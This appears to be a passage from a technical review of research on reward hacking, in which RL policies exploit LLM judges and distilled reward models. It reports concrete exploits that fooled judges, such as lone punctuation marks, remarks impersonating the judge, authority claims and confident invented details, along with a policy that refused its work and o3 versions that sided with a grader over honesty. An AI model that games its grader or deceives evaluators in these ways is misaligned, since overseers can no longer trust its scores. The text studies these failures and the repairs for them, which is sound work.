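| 4B and 8B students that copied long reasoning | Rises to a high level, in the inspected case by deception |
| 8B student that copied medium-length reasoning | Lower on average than with long reasoning, though better than with short |
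| 8B student that copied short reasoning | Falls more severely than with medium-length reasoning |
| 1.7B student that copied long reasoning | Falls, but less than with a 1.7B direct-answer student |
| 4B and 8B students that developed their own reasoning | Falls, as with direct answers |
| 14B direct-answer student with a rubric for each prompt | Falls, as with direct answers |
| Original Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason | Rises a little |

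The students in the fifth row learned only from the reference's scores. On fixed responses, the 4B one nearly matched the student that had copied the reference's reasoning. But only the student that had copied the reasoning trained policies that the reference scored highly, so writing out some reasoning was not enough to produce such policies.

Rubrics didn't replace the reasoning either. The 14B student with rubrics agreed most with the reference on fixed responses, yet policies still learned to exploit it. This may be because a rubric written from the prompt alone describes what a good response should contain but doesn't cover the odd responses a policy discovers later.

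The last row is an ordinary prompted judge, the original Qwen3-4B. It soon gave higher scores to the policies trained with it, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement. Training with a fine-tuned version of the same model led to a far higher reference score. However, the resulting policy refuses to do its work, and Liu and colleagues don't describe what the prompted judge's policy wrote, so that policy could have been more useful.

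*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why judges trained only on verdicts reason poorly. The study trained two versions of a judge on human preferences accompanied by annotators' written reasons. The first was rewarded whenever it chose the right response, while the second had this reward multiplied by a measure of how well its reasons matched the annotators'. Both learned to choose correctly about equally often during training. But the share of human reasons that the first version recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. In the second version, the share of human reasons recovered rose to 37%. A reward for the verdict alone gives a judge too little incentive to check the details, so the first version learned to rely on easier cues,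 which a policy can imitate.

They also trained a policy with each kind of judge. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with the first judge scored 62.0% and the one trained with the second scored 69.1%, up from 41.1% before training. On the hard questions the difference was small (19.1% against 21.2%), and the confidence intervals overlapped. These gains fit the explanation, but they were measured on the same benchmark that the deceptive Llama policy scored so well on.

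A judge can also learn useful reasoning from preference labels without written reasons to copy. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), one 4-billion-parameter model writes an evaluation and a second one turns it into numerical scores. The first model's reward is the probability of the correct ranking under these scores. On new examples, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.712, compared with 0.673 for a plain numerical reward model and 0.588 for a judge that wrote its scores as text. The paper also reports better policies.

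### Direct answers ahead in story writing

Raychev and colleagues compared direct-answer and reasoning students in eight settings, keeping the policy size and student size the same within each setting. They had the reference evaluator compare stories from different policies and stages of training, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead to winning 64% of comparisons.

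| Policy | Student | Lead of the direct-answer student's policy at its peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct answers led to the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and their average advantage over all eight was 126 points. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals account only for chance in the stored comparisons. Each policy comes from a single run, so repeating the training could change some of the results. Averaging the five best stages of each run, instead of taking only the best one, gives the same seven wins.

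Policies trained with reasoning students also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. Larger policies declined earlier. With a 4B reasoning student, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, but they measured progress by KL divergence and tested only two sizes.

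Another experiment compared trained 4B judges with the original Qwen3-4B, each supplying the reward for a 4B policy. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they can't be compared with the ratings used for the table.) When the judges answered directly, the trained judge's policy peaked at 961, against 476 for the original model's policy, and stayed ahead throughout. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge's policy also peaked higher, at 803 against 542, but then declined. At step 460 it was rated 501, while the original model's policy was rated 542.

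That final lead may be chance, since the trained judge's policy was ahead by 577 to 414 only ten steps earlier. The policy's decline from its peak is much clearer. Between steps 320 and 460, its reference rating fell by 301 points while the trained reasoning judge rated it higher and higher. A gap that large means the reference would prefer the step-320 version's story about 85% of the time.

### Do the two studies conflict?

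The two papers conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because their reasoning students were trained differently. Raychev and colleagues' students learned from verdicts alone, with no reference reasoning to copy. Liu and colleagues also trained some students this way, and policies exploited those too.

| Kind of student | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning copied from the reference | High reference score, at least partly by deception | No such student |
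| Reasoning developed from scores or verdicts alone | Reference score falls | Usually a lower peak and a larger decline |
| Direct answers | Reference score collapses | Usually a higher peak and a smaller decline |

The studies disagree about direct-answer students. The reference score collapsed with general instructions but mostly held up with stories. The story runs may have stopped too early for a collapse. In a shorter experiment with a direct-answer student, Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$, which controls how strongly online DPO holds the policy to its starting point. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak reference rating from 357 to 1122. If those policies had already been exploiting the student heavily, more freedom should have lowered the reference rating. Liu and colleagues let their policies move much more freely, with no KL penalty in most runs.

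The reference evaluators could also account for part of the difference. In both studies, the students that did best shared the reference evaluator's format. gpt-oss-120b reasons at length, and the students that had copied its reasoning did better. The story evaluator gives a verdict without reasoning, and students that did the same usually did better. A shared format cannot fully explain the results, because the students of Liu and colleagues that developed their own reasoning also shared gpt-oss-120b's format and still failed. But a student that makes the same mistakes as the reference will train policies that the reference overrates.

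Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. All their judges started from Qwen3 models, so on stories unlike those in the training data, a fine-tuned judge might fall back on the original model's preferences. The direct-answer students and the reference evaluator might then share more of those preferences. They propose a test, which nobody has run yet, comparing the reference evaluator's verdicts with those of the original Qwen3-32B on human stories and on stories from early and late in policy training. If the two models increasingly agree as training proceeds, the reference is losing what it learned from the Reddit votes.

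### Numerical reward models under the same test

Both studies used students that write their verdicts as text. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) returned to reward models that output a number. The reference was two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, whose combined scores labeled pairs of responses for students of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Policies of the same size as the students then trained for 600 steps with a KL penalty.

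They measure exploitation by the share of the gain in reward that has no matching gain in the reference score. With $\Delta_{\text{student}}$ for the gain in the student's score and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the gain in the reference score, both in standard deviations, the share is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{student}}}.$$

For example, if the student's score rises by 2.0 and the reference score by 1.2, the share is 40%. A value above 100% means that the reference score fell.

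| Policy | Reward model | Share of the gain without backing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% |

The policies exploited their reward models heavily, but the reference score leveled off rather than collapsing. In the first Qwen run, the unbacked share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600 because the reward kept rising after the reference score had stopped. Wang, Du and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse, but the evidence for that is thin. Loosening the penalty produced a drop of 0.067 standard deviations from the peak, within the 0.00 to 0.10 range of the other runs, and penalties did not prevent the collapse that Liu and colleagues observed.

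The Qwen and Llama reward models each agreed with the reference on 79.8% of fixed pairs, but the policies trained with them learned almost opposite habits. Wang, Du and colleagues asked each policy ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things.

| Policy | Reward model | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves ordinary questions unanswered |
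|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confidently stated details, so its policies invented them. The Llama model favored responses that looked careful, and its policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Both reward models failed to penalize responses that went along with a user's wrong suggestion, but they gave no extra reward for doing so, and the policies remained about as likely to agree with one as before.

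Training on more labeled pairs reduced the exploitation. In a separate test, Wang, Du and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The unbacked share of the gain averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

### When the reference can be fooled

If the reference score falls while the reward rises, that is good evidence of exploitation, provided the reference is more reliable than the reward on the new responses. A high reference score is much weaker evidence of quality, because the policy may have found an error that the reference shares. gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to a policy that refused to write essays. Adding GPT-4.1 as a second opinion did not expose the problem, but reading the responses did.

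Raychev and colleagues checked their main result with a second evaluator, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared stories from the best stages of the 4B policies trained with 4B and 14B students. The Elo gaps in the first ratings table imply how often the original reference would prefer the direct-answer student's policy.

| Student | Win rate implied by the reference's ratings | Win rate with the second evaluator | 95% interval |
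|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5–57.8% |
| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0–75.8% |

The second evaluator preferred the direct-answer policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In both rows the implied figure lies above the interval, which suggests that much of the advantage depends on the particular reference. The second evaluator also belongs to the Qwen3 family, used different instructions and judged each pair in only one order, so its preferences don't settle which policies write better stories. The responses themselves give some reason for doubt, because in the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B direct-answer student, 94% of the stories from the policy's best stage began with the same line.

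Wang, Du and colleagues used two Gemma 4 models as judges, from a different model family than the policies, the reward models and the reference. The judges preferred the responses of the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen reward model over those of its starting version in 67% of comparisons. But the trained policy also invented details in response to 97% of questions about things that don't exist, up from 83% before training. Ordinary prompts rarely include such questions, so comparing responses to them would not reveal this change. The researchers found it because they had written questions to which they knew any specific answer must be false.

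## Exploitation of prompted judges that are never retrained

A policy can also exploit the mistakes of a judge that developers query directly. Math problems are useful for measuring this because a short program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one, unaffected by invented rules or a confident tone. In the experiments below, the policy learns from a model's verdicts, and the researchers separately check how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

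### Judges that do not see the correct answer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. It assessed whether the solution's final answer was right by outputting "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, and the reward came from the relative probabilities of the two words. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The experiments covered 12 pairings of these policies with eight fixed judges, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

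The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller policy. The AUC measures the judge's skill before training as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The "halfway step" is the step at which the share of wrong answers the judge accepts has risen halfway from its starting value to 100%.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Halfway step | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
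|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 192 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 26 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 44 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 25 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 39 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 19 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 19 | 9% |

(The figure of 192 is an estimate, because three of the four runs with that judge ended before the halfway step.)

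In the second row, the policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems (66) before training, while the judge accepted 57% of its answers (114). The judge therefore accepted at least 48 of the 134 wrong answers (36%), since at most 66 of the accepted answers were correct. After 150 steps, the policy solved only 50 problems, but the judge accepted 182 answers, including at least 132 of the 150 wrong ones (88%). These counts are for the policy's most likely answers. The table's figures come from randomly sampled responses, where the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 26.5% to 86%. The policy had therefore used $(0.86-0.265)/(1-0.265) \approx 81\%$ of the room for exploitation.

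The judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not detectably improve in any of the 12 pairings. The largest average accuracy gain at any checkpoint was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error.

Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, to check whether the small policies had little left to learn. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards caused its flat accuracy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Its failure to improve under a judge is therefore weak evidence about the judges, but its collapse from 33% to 2% under the weakest ones is stronger evidence.

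Accuracy during training would have misled developers. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of sampled rollouts rose early on, for example from 24% to 39% with the Qwen2.5-3B judge. Wang tested saved checkpoints from four pairings and found that the policies' random samples had mostly moved closer to the answers that were already most likely. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose by 13 points for random samples but by only 0.4 points for the most likely answers. The same thing happened early in training when the reward was true correctness.

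The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions written fluently. Wang examined 220 of them with the help of an AI agent and found that 127 set up the problem incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic error.

### What makes a judge easier to exploit

Policies tended to exploit better judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation late in training was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is somewhat too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. Within each model family, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply, but size is a poor guide across families. Among the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the policy used up 37% of the room for exploitation with Qwen, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo-2.

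Wang compared two pairings to test whether the judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own quality. The 3B judge has a wider lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge has over the 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy reached the halfway step about 3.5 times sooner. This favors the judge's own quality as the explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

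Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using verdicts from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of 66.7% and soon exceeded it. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. When the reward was true correctness instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

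So the policy did learn some mathematics from this judge's reward before exploitation became dominant. Developers could have kept that gain by stopping training at the right moment, but on a task without known answers they would not know when to stop. The reward averaged eight verdicts per solution, but the policy could still exploit errors the judge made consistently.

The exploits were cruder than in Wang's experiment. The policy inserted remarks that seemed to come from the judge, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Exploitation came sooner when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. It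 also came sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

A policy's own accuracy limits how far the judge's verdicts can drift from the truth. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$ of all answers, so acceptance exceeds accuracy by

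$$(1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a.$$

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) derives this bound and shows that policies can come close to it. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems without reasoning, judged its own answers and learned from the verdicts through DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, leaving a gap of 74 points, close to the limit of 79. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap was 9 points. Policies therefore have the most room to exploit the judge on tasks they cannot yet do well, which are also the tasks developers most want to train them on.

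Exploitation also depends on luck. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed it and two did not.

### Trivial answers that judges accept

Giving the judge the correct answer makes its task much easier, because it only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one. A program can also do this, but is often too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for example when one answer was in degrees and the other in radians. A language model can recognize that such answers are equivalent.

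A prompted judge can also accept an answer that contains no mathematics. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few generic introductory words, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking correct. The researchers then tested many judges on ten trivial answers, including single punctuation marks and short phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The table shows how often each judge accepted these answers over five sets of problems, and the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

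| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 added examples of empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on normal answers. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88.

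The second-to-last row is relevant to the choice between querying and distilling because an earlier team had trained that 7B model on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. The student accepted trivial answers far less often than its teacher did. A likely reason is that the policy that wrote the training responses rarely produced such answers, so the training data contained few examples of the teacher's mistake. The student's base model was also much less prone to this mistake than the teacher. But these tests used a fixed set of ten known tricks, and a policy trained against the student could find others.

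Some newer models still have this weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone punctuation mark as the correct answer to 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 tricks tested on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge can have a serious flaw that a policy never exploits. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a small judge that accepted lone symbols in 24% of tests, and nothing went wrong. Lyu and colleagues explain such cases by how often the policy produces a trick that the judge then accepts. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the exposure:

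$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in the experiments), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the trick, and $f$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. In one run, 2.13% of the responses claimed special authority for an answer but never gave the answer, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. The exposure, $Npf$, was $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3$. Another trick, pretending to explain why an answer was correct, worked on 90% of problems but appeared in only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, by step 60.

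These tricks rarely arise spontaneously. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used any of the 14 types. Even if the judge had accepted them all, the exposure would have been below 0.03, while every trick that a policy exploited in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the tricks before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by tricks. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and all 14 together made up about a quarter. The experiment can show which trick comes to dominate when many are available, but not how long an ordinary policy would take to find one.

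The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in none of the three without planted tricks. In all 12, the trick it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That trick was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In six further runs with two tricks planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, the policy again exploited the trick with the higher exposure first every time.

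The measure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs a second exploit became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, a response gains an advantage only by using one that works better.

Wang's experiment needed no planting, because wrong but plausible solutions are what a weak policy writes anyway. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, about 76% of the smaller policy's early rollouts were wrong, and the judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers. At 64 rollouts per step, that makes about 13 undeserved acceptances in every step from the beginning. (They don't all come from one trick, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the exposures above.)

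### Why hard prompts matter under GRPO

All the exploitation that Lyu and colleagues saw occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There was none on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses to a prompt, with a reward of 1 for each and 0 for the others, an accepted response has the advantage

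$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}.$$

The factor 7/8 comes from the software dividing by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation. If a trick earns the only reward in its group, $q = 1/8$ and its advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, $q = 6/8$ and the trick's advantage falls to 0.54. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted trick therefore had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems as on easy ones.

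The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, though the difference in acceptance also appeared within a single source. Developers often remove easy prompts from GRPO training to avoid groups with identical rewards. When the judge is imperfect, removing them also gives more weight to each response that tricks the judge.

### Repairs

A simple addition to a judge's training data can teach it to reject trivial answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these sentences as wrong and added them to the training data of the 7B verifier. Its acceptance of trivial answers fell to 0.1%, although none of the ten test answers had appeared in the new examples. According to Wang, the earlier study *AdvJudge-Zero* found that a similarly trained judge also prevented such exploits during GRPO. But this fix requires training the judge,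 so developers lose one of the advantages of a prompted judge.

Changes to the prompt gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason first and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average acceptance of trivial answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the two answers, worked very well on mathematics, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of competition problems. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs to see the question.

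None of this helps much against fluent wrong solutions when the judge has no correct answer to compare them with. Requiring agreement between judges did not help much either. Zhou counted an answer as accepted only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. The three judges still passed 55% of the wrong answers from the policy trained on its own verdicts. When Zhou used this panel as the reward, the share of the policy's wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

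Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's did work. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute the problem, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. The model could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing a candidate answer had biased its judgment. In another version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer at all, and Zhou also used its verdicts as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

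This repair, in which the judge first writes its own answer, needs a judge that can do the task and an answer that can be compared exactly. When Zhou applied it to programming problems, it helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The repair doesn't suit the task of summarizing the flatmate post, because there is no single correct summary.

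Kenton and colleagues tried debate, in which the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge gave its verdict. The critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held steady. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploitation. The critic also exploited the judge in early trials without a word limit, winning nearly every debate by writing at length.

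### Policies that learn to side with the grader

So far, policies have found flaws by chance and repeated what was rewarded. A more capable policy might instead work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

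| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the earlier version's behavior by 16 points and the later version's by 78. In coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over the run on average, though not equally in every test. Højmark and colleagues did not compare prompted judges with distilled ones, and a policy could learn this tendency under either. But a policy that reasons about its grader could deliberately look for flaws in the grader, and exposure measured on the starting policy would then underestimate the danger.

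### A fine-tuned verifier and its untuned base

The closest evidence on whether training a judge makes it easier to exploit comes from one pair of small verifiers. Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, write several verdicts on each of many answers. They kept about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's and fine-tuned the model on them, including the reasoning. The result is close to a distilled generative judge, except that the small model wrote the reasoning itself and GPT-4o was used only to select examples.

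They then trained Qwen2.5-7B policies with GRPO. A program checked each answer first, and the verifier judged only the answers the program rejected. Lyu and colleagues later used the same two verifiers as the only reward, with three runs per verifier on hard problems with planted tricks. Precision in the table is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts.

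| Measurement | Untuned base | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: precision on answers the program rejected | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Huang and colleagues: recall on the same answers | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Huang and colleagues: policy's best average benchmark score | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Huang and colleagues: exploitation during training | None seen | After about 450 steps |
| Lyu and colleagues: accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 0.933 | 0.979 |
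| Lyu and colleagues: accepts a lone punctuation mark | 13% | 63% |
| Lyu and colleagues: accepts a bare opening phrase | 37% | 61% |
| Lyu and colleagues: runs with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on ordinary answers and easier to exploit. In the first experiment, the policy learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Its best score was barely above 55.0, the score of a policy trained with the program alone, so exploitation had removed most of the benefit of adding a verifier. Exposure also explains the one run in which a policy exploited the untuned base, since that was the only run in which any trick's exposure exceeded 1.92.

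The evidence is weaker than the agreement between the two studies suggests. Exploitation appeared in all three runs with the fine-tuned verifier and in one of three with its base. If four of the six runs would have shown exploitation with either verifier, all three fine-tuned runs would be among them by chance one time in five. The prompts also differed, since in both studies the fine-tuned verifier saw the question and its base did not. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question can remove most of a judge's tendency to accept trivial answers, so some of the effect attributed to fine-tuning may come from the prompt.

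Training a verifier doesn't always make it easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify, which was trained to give a verdict without reasoning, and it was much harder to exploit than the 7B student of Qwen2.5-72B. With the 3B version of xVerify as the verifier, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy kept improving. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. That explanation may hold only when the judge's task is a simple comparison, because Liu and colleagues, whose judges had no correct answer to compare with, saw policies badly exploit students that answered without reasoning.

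### The missing race between a judge and its copy

None of these experiments trains one policy against a judge and another against a reward model distilled from that same judge, on problems with known answers. The fine-tuned verifier was not distilled from the untuned base model, and Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B with its student only on a fixed list of tricks.

In such a race, researchers would regularly record true accuracy and the share of wrong answers that each reward accepts. They would also have the judge score the answers from the copy's run, to separate the mistakes that the copy inherited from the judge from those that distillation introduced. The race would take little computing with small models, since Wang's entire study, with more than 40 training runs, took about 67 hours on a single A100 GPU.

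## Trials of rubric-guided and reasoning judges as rewards

On open-ended tasks, a judge has no correct answer to compare responses with, so it must determine what a good response contains and may apply a different standard to each rollout. Developers have tried to make these judgments more reliable by giving the judge a rubric or training it to reason before it scores.

### Computing a reward from a rubric

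Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded pitfalls positively, so a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for the flatmate post. Summary D covers everything except the deadline.

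| Criterion | Weight | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the flatmate is two months behind on rent | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States the choice between paying his share and telling the landlord | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions that both names are on the lease | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the Friday deadline | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids telling her what to do | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 4.3/4.3 = 1.00 | 3.6/4.3 = 0.84 | 0.9/4.3 = 0.21 |

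B earns 0.21 only because it gives no advice, so an empty summary would earn the same. Other studies, including *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, allow negative weights for pitfalls and divide by the sum of the positive weights. B would then get 0 and D 2.7/3.4 = 0.79. The choice of scoring method makes no difference under standard GRPO, because for any one prompt the two versions differ only by a linear rescaling.

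In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge therefore weighs the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way and found fixed weights brittle, though a weighted sum is easier to inspect. In a third method, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the judge return a separate verdict on every criterion in a single call.

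### What a rubric adds to a plain score

Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric includes criteria for the right formula, a dose of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and the reason for correcting the acidosis only partly at first. A judge can check for these points without knowing how to treat acidosis.

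GRPO trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 16 responses per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged every response. In the baseline, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. When the judge instead used a rubric to give a single overall score, the policy achieved a relative gain over the baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of the gain there may come from judging errors that the policy learned to exploit during training.

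A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received besides the question and the response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
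| A rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

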